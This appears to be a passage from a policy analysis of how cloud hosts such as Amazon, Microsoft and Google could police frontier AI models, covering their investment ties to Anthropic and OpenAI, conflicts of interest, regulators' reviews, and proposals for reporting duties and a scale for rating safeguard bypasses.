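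This is a real reply to the claim that nobody is answerable, but Anthropic, the company that would hold the other to account, has its own interests. If the review fails, both companies may prefer to settle the matter quietly, and the hospitals have probably never seen the agreement and can't enforce it.

Courts don't always accept the way companies divide responsibility in their contracts. Cobbe and colleagues describe how the Court of Justice of the European Union, in data protection law, looks at who actually influences the use of personal data, whatever the contract says. A company can be responsible for data it has never had access to. By the same reasoning, Anthropic might share responsibility for the review on Bedrock because it required the review, even though it can't see the prompts. But courts may not extend this reasoning from personal data to the misuse of models.

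Critics of the diffusion argument can also point out that a large host is much easier to hold accountable than thousands of customers. The criminal group can dissolve its two companies overnight, whereas Amazon has a known address, plenty of money and a reputation to protect. Cobbe and colleagues, whose work supplies much of the case for the diffusion argument, also support this reply, because they call Amazon, Microsoft and Google systemically important and want regulators to give them particular attention.

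Cloud hosts would be convenient to hold to account, but that requires a body with the power to question them and impose consequences. The reporting laws in California and New York don't provide that power when someone misuses another company's model on a host's platform.

Hosts may also have to answer to several bodies with different demands, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A privacy regulator might criticise AWS for keeping customers' prompts for 30 days, while the police investigating the hospital attack would wish it had kept them longer.

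## What investment ties do to a host's judgement

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also answer to shareholders, whose returns now depend partly on the developers these companies host. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and warns that the resulting conflicts of interest are hard to foresee or reduce.

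A host has an investor-host tie if it holds a developer's shares or debt, or if the developer has committed to large purchases from it. The tie could make the host too lenient with the developer, or too harsh if the host also sells competing models. An investor might also learn enough about the developer to oversee it better than an outsider could.

### What each tie gives a host reason to do

A host that owns shares in a model developer loses money when bad news lowers the share price, so it has a reason to keep a safety problem quiet. It loses much more if the problem later causes a disaster, so it also has a reason to get the problem fixed. Owning shares therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a host will be lenient.

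Amazon has lent Anthropic money as convertible debt, which the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Amazon has converted only part of this debt, and chose not to waive a cap that limits further conversion, but it gains and loses from the rest almost as if it already held the shares. A lender normally worries less about the share price than a shareholder does, because the borrower still has to repay the loan if the shares do badly. That protects Amazon very little, because its conversion prices are so low. The loans convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold its shares at $83, so the price would have to fall by about 94% before Amazon did better by taking its money back.

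Purchase commitments can make a host more lenient or stricter. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 or pay the shortfall, and it can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the agreement, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. This could free Amazon to be strict, since Anthropic can't easily respond by taking its business elsewhere.

But Amazon gets paid only if Anthropic can afford it. Anthropic has promised about $276 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft together. That is nearly eight times its revenue for the year to September, which thezvi, a newsletter that went through the prospectus closely, puts at $35 billion. Anthropic has to keep growing to pay these bills, so a safety measure that slowed its growth would also put the hosts' income at risk. Amazon's lawyers would presumably also check whether suspending Claude could count as a material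 breach.

Sales fees give a host a simpler reason not to delist a model, because delisting ends its fees from that model. The host loses less if customers switch to another model in its catalogue, since it collects a fee on that one instead.

If only one host has the right to sell a developer's models, its threat to refuse them is more powerful because the developer has no other cloud to turn to. However, the host is also less likely to carry out the threat, because the exclusive right is worth a lot to it.

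A host with rights to a developer's technology can put the developer's models into its own products. If the host has a licence and a copy of a model, it can release the model before the developer thinks it is ready. The usual roles are then reversed, and the developer needs a way to stop the host.

A seat on the developer's board would let a host ask about safety tests before a release and vote on who runs the company. A board observer can listen but not vote. Amazon has neither at Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit, and Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes unless sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic lets a trust choose most of its directors, and the trust's members are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Amazon and Google, the two largest outside investors, therefore have over $300 billion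 at stake but almost no formal say, so they have to rely on persuasion and commercial pressure.

### The deals as of November 2026

Microsoft's tie to OpenAI is the oldest, dating from a $1 billion investment in 2019. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the two companies announced that Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake then worth about $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. Microsoft kept the exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through an API, and a licence to use OpenAI's technology until 2032.

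That exclusive right lasted another six months. Under the April 2026 agreement, OpenAI can sell through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft would therefore hurt OpenAI less by refusing to sell a model than it would have a year ago, but it would still lose almost as much if OpenAI did badly.

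Amazon was an investor in OpenAI by then. In February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion, with $15 billion first and the rest subject to conditions. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its earlier $38 billion contract with AWS.

The figures for Anthropic come from its prospectus, mostly as Lichtenberg reports it. Microsoft's purchase commitment comes from an October version of the prospectus, described in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026).

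| Host and developer | Host's investment | What the developer must buy | Sales and technology | Formal say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025, probably less after later funding rounds | $250 billion of Azure services | Sells OpenAI's models; licence to 2032; capped share of revenue to 2030 | No board seat; an observer from 2023 to 2024 |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 14.6%, or 23.6% if Amazon converted all its debt | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Sells Claude for a fee | No votes, board seat or observer |
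| Google–Anthropic | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Sells Claude for a fee | No votes |
| Microsoft–Anthropic | Apparently under 5% | $44.9 billion | Sells Claude for a fee | None known |
| Amazon–OpenAI | Up to $50 billion, partly conditional | About $138 billion over several years | Sells OpenAI's models | None known |

Outsiders can only infer Microsoft's stake in Anthropic. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic discloses only Amazon and Google's parent as significant shareholders and doesn't name most holders below 5%. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion, and it bought more shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of those shares, so Microsoft can't have bought more than $6 billion.

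Published percentages for the same stake can also differ widely. Alba and colleagues put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at roughly 9% before the listing, on a count that included shares Anthropic might issue in future. They left out shares from Amazon's unconverted debt, which they thought would add about another 11%.

All three hosts of Claude own part of Anthropic, so a regulator could not choose a disinterested one to judge a dispute over Claude's safety. Amazon and Microsoft also own part of OpenAI.

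### What the competition authorities asked

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then chaired by Lina Khan, opened an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024. A year later, its staff published findings on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained equity, rights to a share of revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

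FTC staff identified three risks to competition. The partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and skilled engineers, raise a developer's cost of changing cloud providers, and give the investors sensitive technical and business information that their rivals lack. Staff did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships to decide whether any amounted to a merger it could investigate. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's did not, because Anthropic's UK sales were too small and the two companies' combined market share was too low. The decision was based on size and did not establish that the tie was harmless, although *Investor and Informant* (aicentral) describes it as clearing the relationship. Amazon had invested $4 billion at the time, and its total investment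 has since reached about $18 billion.

In November 2024 the CMA decided that Google had not gained "material influence" (the power to affect a company's business policy) over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had a high level of material influence, but not control, over OpenAI's commercial policy. Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, so the CMA found no change large enough to count as a new merger.

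The finding about Microsoft is evidence for the leverage argument, because a host needs some influence over a developer's policy to make the developer keep a safety commitment. But the CMA examined influence over commercial policy, and neither authority examined whether an investor delays reporting a dangerous fault or keeps selling a model that it would otherwise suspend. Their reviews also predate the largest deals in the table.

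Khan told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. The FTC is now investigating safety separately, and sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify on 26 October, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

### What a suspension would cost Amazon

At the listing price of $83, Amazon's 1.94 billion Anthropic shares were worth about $161 billion, so each 1% fall in the price costs Amazon about $1.6 billion. (Multiplying 14.6% by the widely reported $1.5 trillion valuation gives $219 billion, which is too high, because that valuation counts shares that Anthropic hasn't issued yet.)

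Suppose Amazon finds a serious fault in Claude and considers publicly suspending it on Bedrock for a month. If the news took 5% off Anthropic's share price, Amazon's stake in Anthropic would lose about $8 billion in value.

The lost fees would be far smaller. Anthropic's payments to its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. If Amazon received a third of that amount, it earned about $150 million a month.

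The purchase agreement matters only if the suspension puts it at risk. If there were a 1% chance that Anthropic could use the suspension to get out of the whole $110 billion commitment, the expected cost to Amazon would be $1.1 billion.

Doing nothing is also risky. Suppose the fault could lead to a disaster that the suspension would certainly prevent. Suppose also that the disaster would halve Anthropic's share price and cost Amazon $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. It would also create a 10% chance that Anthropic never paid the $110 billion, an expected loss of $11 billion.

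The last column of the table shows how likely the disaster has to be before Amazon saves money by suspending Claude. It is the cost of suspending divided by the cost of the disaster.

| Interests counted | Cost of suspending | Cost of a disaster | Suspending pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees and Amazon's own reputation | $0.15 billion | $5 billion | 3% |
| The above and Amazon's shares | $8.2 billion | $85.5 billion | 9.6% |
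| The above and the purchase agreement | $9.3 billion | $96.5 billion | 9.6% |

With these assumptions, owning the shares makes Amazon tolerate about three times as much risk before it suspends the model. A bigger stake wouldn't raise that threshold much. Even if Amazon converted all its debt to shares, the threshold would rise only to 9.8%, because the larger holding would also lose more in a disaster. For the same reason, the purchase agreement has almost no effect on the threshold.

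The result changes if Amazon can get the fault fixed without publicity. If the share price doesn't move and Amazon loses only a month's fees, acting makes sense even if the risk of a disaster is just 0.2%. A large shareholder therefore has an unusually strong reason to get faults fixed and to do it quietly. That may protect the public from this fault, but regulators and other hosts, whose models may have the same weakness, would learn less than they would from a public suspension.

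The calculation leaves out harm that nobody makes Amazon or Anthropic pay for. If criminals used the fault to attack hospitals, the hospitals' losses would count only as far as they led to lawsuits, lost sales or a lower share price. A regulator concerned about the hospitals might want Claude suspended at a risk well below 3%.

Amazon's executives may also care less about an $8 billion loss than the table implies. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, Amazon was worth $2.79 trillion a few days before the listing, so the loss would be about 0.3% of its value. But Anthropic accounts for most of the $62.9 billion that Amazon gained on its private investments between January and September, according to Lichtenberg. Executives who have reported gains that large may be reluctant to report a loss.

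Amazon also can't sell its shares for the next six months to a year, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* quotes Jassy as saying that Amazon plans to hold them for a long period. A long-term holder can ignore a fall in the share price that lasts a few weeks, but it would still lose money if a disaster happened in three years.

A 5% fall is also small compared with ordinary trading so far. On their first day, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed at $97.17 (Ekonomist, *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde*). Amazon's holding lost about $28 billion in value between the opening and the close, without any safety scandal.

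Anthropic had no public share price when Amazon warned officials about Fable 5 in June. If Amazon did the same today, investors could react within minutes, and Amazon's shareholders could see what the warning had cost them.

### Will an investor go easy on its partner?

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a formal way to prevent leniency, their joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said in 2023 that the board had to approve either company's release of models above a certain level of capability, so in principle neither could release such a model without the other's agreement.

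In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had broken this arrangement. He said that in 2022 the company had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, containing an unreleased version of GPT-4, without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model. After the article came out, it confirmed that some small tests had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand. It said the board approved them later.

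In the test in India, the host itself took the risk, whereas people who worry about lenient investors usually imagine the developer taking risks while the host looks away. Microsoft had the model because of its partnership with OpenAI, and wanted to use it to compete with Google in search. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing, so it was in a weak position to object. According to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the outside directors on OpenAI's board learned of the test from an employee rather than from Altman.

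The test was reportedly small, and nobody has shown that it hurt anyone. Still, it is good evidence that a shared safety board can fail even when both companies have agreed to its rules. Outsiders learned of the breach more than a year later, and only because a former employee talked.

Microsoft's part in OpenAI's November 2023 crisis is better known and harder to interpret. OpenAI's board had a legal duty to put its mission ahead of investors' profits. It dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, who later criticised the export controls on Fable 5, was among the directors who voted to remove him. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

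Within three days, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. If they had gone, Microsoft would have had most of OpenAI's staff and a licence to its technology. Altman was back in charge five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership.

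Nadella's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to leave much more credible. Microsoft thus helped defeat a board whose job was to restrain OpenAI, even though it had no vote on that board. This is a strong reason not to rely on Anthropic's non-voting shares to prevent investor influence, because an investor that also supplies computing and could hire the staff has other ways to influence the company.

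Microsoft's effort to keep OpenAI together is weaker evidence that it excused a safety failure. OpenAI's directors never publicly accused Altman of releasing a dangerous model. Microsoft also had customers who depended on OpenAI, so a host with no shares in the company might have done the same.

Amazon's warning in June 2026 is the best evidence against the claim that investors are lenient with companies they have invested in. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* calls it unusual, to put it mildly, for a major investor to turn in such a company. Amazon could have told only Anthropic, but it also told officials who could take the model off the market and gave them a written report.

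However, Amazon probably didn't expect what followed. It spoke to officials privately and doesn't seem to have suspended Fable 5 on Bedrock, so it may have hoped for a quiet fix, as the incentives in the example favour. The warning shows that a host with a large stake can still raise concerns, but not that Amazon would have publicly delisted Claude.

Comparing how one host treats different developers would be more informative, but the most obvious case, Microsoft's delay of Grok 4, is poor evidence of whether investment ties affect a host's judgement. Microsoft has no known stake in xAI, which makes Grok, but Grok's pro-Hitler messages would have worried Microsoft even if it had invested in xAI.

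### Will a competitor be too harsh?

Amazon had reasons to welcome Anthropic's trouble in June. It sells its own Nova models, and on 1 June, eight days before Fable 5 came out, it began selling OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Bedrock. aicentral points out that the export controls affected none of the competing models in Amazon's catalogue. A customer who lost access to Fable 5 could switch to GPT-5.5 in the same Bedrock account, and Amazon would still get paid.

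This explanation looks weaker once Amazon's investments are included. At the listing price, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value costs Amazon about $1.6 billion. To make up that loss, Amazon's investment in OpenAI would have to rise by about 11% if it were $15 billion, or by about 3% if it were the full $50 billion. These figures use November's share price, and Anthropic was worth less in June, but hurting Anthropic to help OpenAI would probably still have been a bad trade for Amazon.

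Amazon's relationship with the government seems a more likely motive. If Amazon had kept quiet and the White House had heard about the fault from another company that contacted officials that week, Amazon could have damaged its standing with a very large customer. It was also selling Fable 5 itself, so it could expect some of the blame for an attack.

Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought it described a technique defenders use, not a real bypass, according to The Decoder. If she is right, Amazon overstated the danger, but it could have done so out of either excessive caution or rivalry. Amazon's internal messages from that week might show which, but none are public. On the available evidence, caution about the government and its own reputation explains Amazon's behaviour better than rivalry does.

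Google has more to gain from weakening Claude, because it sells Gemini to many of the same businesses. Suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude through Google. If Google keeps $16, the average fee that Reuters estimated for 2025, Anthropic gets $84. Google's 13.4% stake gives it an interest in about $11 of that, for a total of about $27. If the customer switches to Gemini, Google receives the whole $100. The real gap is smaller, because Google has to pay to develop Gemini and earns money from selling computing to Anthropic, but Google probably still prefers to sell Gemini.

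Google has nevertheless kept selling Claude and bought another $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing. All three hosts also kept Claude when the Pentagon's designation gave them an easy excuse to drop it.

A host could instead harm a competitor in ways that are much harder to see. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may favour their own models and may prioritise their own computing needs and those of other customers, including competitors of Anthropic in which they have invested. For example, Amazon could give OpenAI newer chips first and tell Anthropic that it had no more capacity. Because computing is in short supply, this would be hard to tell from an ordinary shortage.

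A host could use safety as an excuse to delay a competitor's models. For example, it might take three weeks to check a new Claude model and three days to check its own. Comparing how long hosts take to approve each developer's models would help expose this, as long as the comparison allowed for models that needed more checking.

### Does an investor know enough to be a better overseer?

An investor knows some things about an AI developer that other companies don't. The FTC staff found that cloud partners had access to sensitive technical and business information. Anthropic says that its hosts can see its prices and commercial terms, and may learn things about its operations that help them compete.

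Most of this information has little to do with safety. Anthropic's prices, for example, don't show whether its latest model can help someone make a biological weapon.

Microsoft probably knows more about OpenAI's technology than Amazon or Google knows about Anthropic's, because its licence lets it use OpenAI's models in its own products. It also shared a safety board with OpenAI. Yet OpenAI's directors surprised Microsoft when they dismissed Altman, so it evidently had little idea how much they had lost trust in him. In India, Microsoft knew what it was testing and went ahead anyway, so better information would not have prevented that breach.

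Amazon probably didn't need an investor's inside knowledge to find the Fable 5 bypass either, because the model was already on public sale. Its large investment may have helped indirectly by giving it good reason to pay for such tests.

The conditions attached to the investments suggest that the hosts most wanted to know whether Anthropic would meet capacity and performance targets. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in instalments of $5 billion, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit. Alba and colleagues report that Google's further investment depends on performance targets. Reports of the prospectus mention no instalment that depends on passing a safety test. Even if one did, withholding the money might not worry Anthropic much, because it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June,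 before it raised more in the listing.

Telling investors more about safety would also create a problem for competition. To judge whether Claude's safeguards work, Amazon would need to know how Anthropic trained them and where they fail. The same details could help Amazon improve its own Nova models. A safety regulator that relied on Amazon as an overseer would therefore want Anthropic to tell Amazon more than a competition authority would like.

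## Proposals to make enforcement through hosts effective and fair

A host's conflicts of interest would matter less if the law specified when the host must act, whom it must tell and how it must treat the customers it cuts off. Few such rules exist, but scholars and companies have proposed some, and the events of June 2026 suggest others.

### What the White House has asked of hosts

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts no duty on hosts. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. The developer can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Amazon, Microsoft and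 Google could take part as developers of their own models, but the order includes no request or requirement for them as sellers of other companies' models.

The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing for the release or distribution of new models. This limit applies only to that section, and ten days later the Commerce Department used its separate export powers to stop foreigners from using Fable 5. A general duty on hosts would probably need a new statute.

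The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. Under it, companies "developing and deploying" frontier models would set up internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method.

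A host arguably deploys Claude by offering it to customers, but the controls mainly concern what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it breaks into computer systems unintentionally. The four layers don't include vetting customers, reporting their misuse or removing a model from a catalogue.

Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch where the executives agreed on its text (*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Stan, 2026). Google signed, so it is the only one of the three hosts with even a voluntary commitment under the accord.

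The accord originally had no timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the signatories agreed on some dates on 3 December. The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The task force could recommend duties for hosts, but neither the executive order nor the accord contains any yet.

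### A duty to report and act

A statute could set duties for any company that runs a frontier model for customers. Once its staff confirmed serious misuse, the company would have to suspend the account, tell the developer and a named agency within 72 hours, and keep the relevant records for a year.

This would close the gap in California's law, which does not require AWS to report misuse of Claude on Bedrock. In the hospital example, a report from AWS could have led Anthropic to look for similar requests in Foundry. The records would also have survived AWS's 30-day deletion.

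Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers should have legal duties in addition to the rules for developers. Their examples of enforcement include refusing to run a model that lacks a required licence and disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. Both would be unusual steps for a host to take on its own authority, and a statute would give it legal protection.

This duty, however, starts only when the host knows about the misuse. In the hospital example, the suspicious requests stayed below AWS's threshold of 20 a month, and under the statute AWS could reduce its legal risk by raising that threshold to 40. Lawmakers could require hosts to search for misuse, but in the United States that raises constitutional problems.

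### Searching on the government's behalf

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines these problems for companies that rent out computing power for training. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, but not against searches by private companies. AWS can therefore scan prompts for its own purposes and pass on what it finds. If it scans them mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as the government's agent and apply the Amendment.

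Courts have already considered whether platforms that search for images of child sexual abuse are acting for the government. US law requires online platforms to report the images they discover, but doesn't require them to look for them. A federal appeals court relied on that difference when it held that Google was not acting for the government. In another case, Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose for monitoring its platform was enough to reach the same result. Lu concludes that a duty to report known misuse would probably survive a challenge, but a duty to inspect customers' data in new ways might not.

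Hosts of ready-made models can more easily argue that they scan for business reasons than the companies Lu studied, which gave no public sign of looking at what customers trained. AWS, for example, already runs classifiers on prompts under its own terms. A law requiring the same scanning could weaken that argument, even if AWS scanned exactly as before.

Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software flagged but no employee looked at. In some parts of the country, police might need a warrant to read a flagged GPT-5.5 prompt, which AWS reviews automatically, but not a Fable 5 prompt that an AWS reviewer had already read.

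A host could try to rely on customers' consent. Courts also disagree about consent, and some accept it only if the terms make clear that the company will help law enforcement. The claims handler from the earlier examples never accepted AWS's terms, so the argument is weaker in her case than in the vendor's.

The hosts themselves could object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make a company speak. Courts usually allow a law to require companies to disclose plain facts, such as a customer's name or payment details. Lu thinks they may be stricter about subjective judgements, such as whether a customer's model could help with an attack. A statute would be safer if it made AWS report that an account had sent 40 flagged requests on certain dates, and left investigators to decide what the customer intended.

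Lu thinks that requiring a host to write software that unlocks encrypted data would probably count as compelled speech. The courts have not settled this. Apple raised the argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to bypass an iPhone's security, but the FBI got into the phone another way. The question could come up again if AWS carries out its plan to let large customers hold their own encryption keys.

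A regulator could avoid much of this by testing hosts with accounts that imitate misuse and publishing the results, instead of telling hosts how to search. A host that raised its threshold to avoid learning about misuse would score worse. But if poor scores led to heavy fines, a court might still decide that the government was compelling the searches.

### Whether the tools are ready

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy is the most direct evidence on whether hosts could carry out such duties. Ansari finds that fifteen of its twenty mechanisms have a technical basis in commercial use. A mechanism gets this rating, the highest, if a major provider already uses the underlying technology. The rating doesn't measure how reliable the mechanism is or how well it resists an attacker. For example, providers already use classifiers that score prompts, but that doesn't establish how much misuse the classifiers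 catch.

The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five, and rated the other two one step less ready. Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance would produce. This version of kappa penalises near misses lightly. If every disagreement counts in full, it falls to 0.53, which is only moderate agreement.

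Seven ratings are too few to conclude much from. If the second rater had marked down the rest at the same rate, about six of the twenty mechanisms would have dropped a step, possibly including some of the fifteen. The conclusion that much of the technology exists seems more reliable than the exact count.

Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, since a dishonest operator can lie about which model it is serving or tamper with the evidence. Amazon is much easier to regulate, because a law can give it strong reasons to cooperate and a regulator can fine it if it doesn't. The ratings therefore support asking the three large hosts to use tools they already have, but not relying on those tools everywhere.

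### One channel for safety findings

Accounts still differ over how much Anthropic knew about the government's concerns before the June 2026 ultimatum. If Amazon had been required to send the same written report on the Fable 5 bypass to Anthropic and a designated public body at the same time, Anthropic and the officials would have been discussing the same evidence from the start.

The public body would need staff who could repeat the test. One candidate for this role is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards. Another is the clearinghouse that the June order created under the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. It coordinates finding and fixing software flaws, so officials would have to extend its work to flaws in a model's safeguards.

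Anthropic promised in June to join the clearinghouse and to notify the government when someone finds a significant bypass. This promise covers what Anthropic learns, but Anthropic's announcement included no matching promise from Amazon. Anthropic also opened a programme for security researchers to report suspected bypasses of Fable 5, but those reports go to the developer.

Telling the government at once could make overreaction more likely. Officials would receive findings before the developer had checked them, and more people would know about an unfixed fault. Hosts might also stop recording minor problems if each one could lead to a shutdown.

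The rules could deal with this by sending every report to the public body immediately but requiring it to give the developer a day to respond before recommending any restriction, unless someone was already using the fault in an attack. If the developer got the report first and decided whether to pass it on, it could withhold damaging findings, and a host with a large investment in the developer might willingly allow this.

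Although no channel can stop an executive from phoning a cabinet secretary, the law could require officials to record the call and send the developer a summary within hours.

### A scale for the severity of bypasses

A shared channel is more useful if people agree on what counts as serious. The scale that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners scores a bypass on four criteria. The first two measure what an attacker gains from it, and the other two measure how soon it could cause real harm. The last column of the table is an unofficial attempt to score the June bypass using the draft.

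| Criterion | What gives a high score | The bypass of June 2026 | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Even experts can work much faster than with existing tools | Less capable models found the same flaws | Low |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | It led the model to identify several flaws and write one demonstration of an attack | Low or moderate |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | It works within a try or two and takes little skill | Anthropic called it simple, but a demonstration is not a working attack | Uncertain |
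| Discoverability | The technique is easy to obtain or already public | Amazon found it within about two days; officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had it too | Uncertain |

The scale would probably have improved the argument on that Friday. Anthropic's claim that other models could produce the same results was about capability gain, and officials could have tested it in a few hours by giving those models the same prompts. Officials and Anthropic could still have disagreed about the last two criteria, but they would have known that those were the points in dispute.

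The scale might not have prevented the order, because it scores only what a particular bypass makes possible, and the administration's wider worry was about the strength of the model behind the safeguards. An official could reasonably fear that one small flaw in the safeguards meant there were larger ones. Anthropic separates minor bypasses, which allow requests that are probably harmless, from universal ones, which allow a whole class of harmful behaviour. It reported that nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5 by 30 June, but someone could still find one after that date.

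Anthropic announced the scale on 30 June as a work in progress, invited other companies to join and promised more details soon. The announcement didn't include a method for combining the four scores, and the choice of method could decide the result. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3, and a bypass scores 0 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 3 for ease and 2 for discoverability. Averaging the scores gives 1.5, half the maximum, even though the bypass gives attackers nothing new, while multiplying them gives 0. A later version may have settled this, and a sensible version would not rank a bypass as severe if it added no capability.

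The companies doing the scoring also have a stake in the result. Anthropic would prefer a low score for Claude and a competitor might prefer a high one, while Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Two teams, one from a public body, could score each bypass separately and publish any large disagreement. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and could finish the work at those meetings, but Amazon and Microsoft, two of the drafting partners, didn't sign the accord.

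### Warnings between hosts

When AWS bans a fraud ring, it could send Microsoft and Google a short warning with the ring's company registration number, payment details, the type of violation and the strength of the evidence. The warning would expire after, say, a year.

A customer flagged by mistake could lose access to all three platforms if the other hosts acted on a warning without checking it. A host that receives a warning should therefore do its own check before refusing anyone.

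Competition law is a more serious obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who jointly refuse to deal with someone invite suspicion. Hosts that share evidence and decide separately are safer than hosts that agree on a ban, but they still take a risk if they also exchange prices or other commercial information, or if they always reach the same decision within an hour.

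The risk is much greater when the target is a developer. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to delist Claude, they would remove a model that competes with their own. Joint action would harm Anthropic far more than a delisting by one host.

Lawmakers could give hosts limited protection for sharing warnings about customers and leave joint action against developers to a public authority. A regulator that ordered all three hosts to remove a model would have to justify the order, and the hosts would not need to agree among themselves. But a mistaken order would affect every platform at once.

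### Separating security from sales and investment

A host could give its security staff the final decision on suspensions and keep them apart from the people who manage its investments or sell its services. Sales staff could explain who a customer is but couldn't veto a suspension. The security staff would record anyone who tried to influence them and would report to directors whose pay didn't depend on cloud revenue.

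This arrangement would be weakest at the level of Amazon's chief executive, who is responsible for its cloud, its own models and its investment in Anthropic. The security staff would also know about the investment from the news, but they could still resist pressure. A written record would make it harder for an executive to overrule them quietly and help a court or regulator find out later why the host had waited.

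Ramzanali (2025) proposes a much stronger separation in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group. Companies that provide cloud infrastructure couldn't also own AI models and applications that depend on it, and the separated companies couldn't share staff or board members. Precedents include US laws that stopped railways from owning coal mines and limited banks to banking. Ramzanali argues that shareholders might benefit, because some customers avoid a cloud company that competes with them.

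If AWS were separated from Amazon, which makes Nova, it would have less reason to treat Claude harshly. A statute's definition of common ownership would determine whether the plan also ended Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Even without shares in Anthropic, a separate AWS would want its sales fees and the $110 billion Anthropic has promised to spend. Separation would therefore reduce AWS's incentive to be harsh with a rival more than its incentive to be lenient with a large customer. It might also leave AWS with fewer people who know how to test a frontier model.

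### Notice, reasons and appeal

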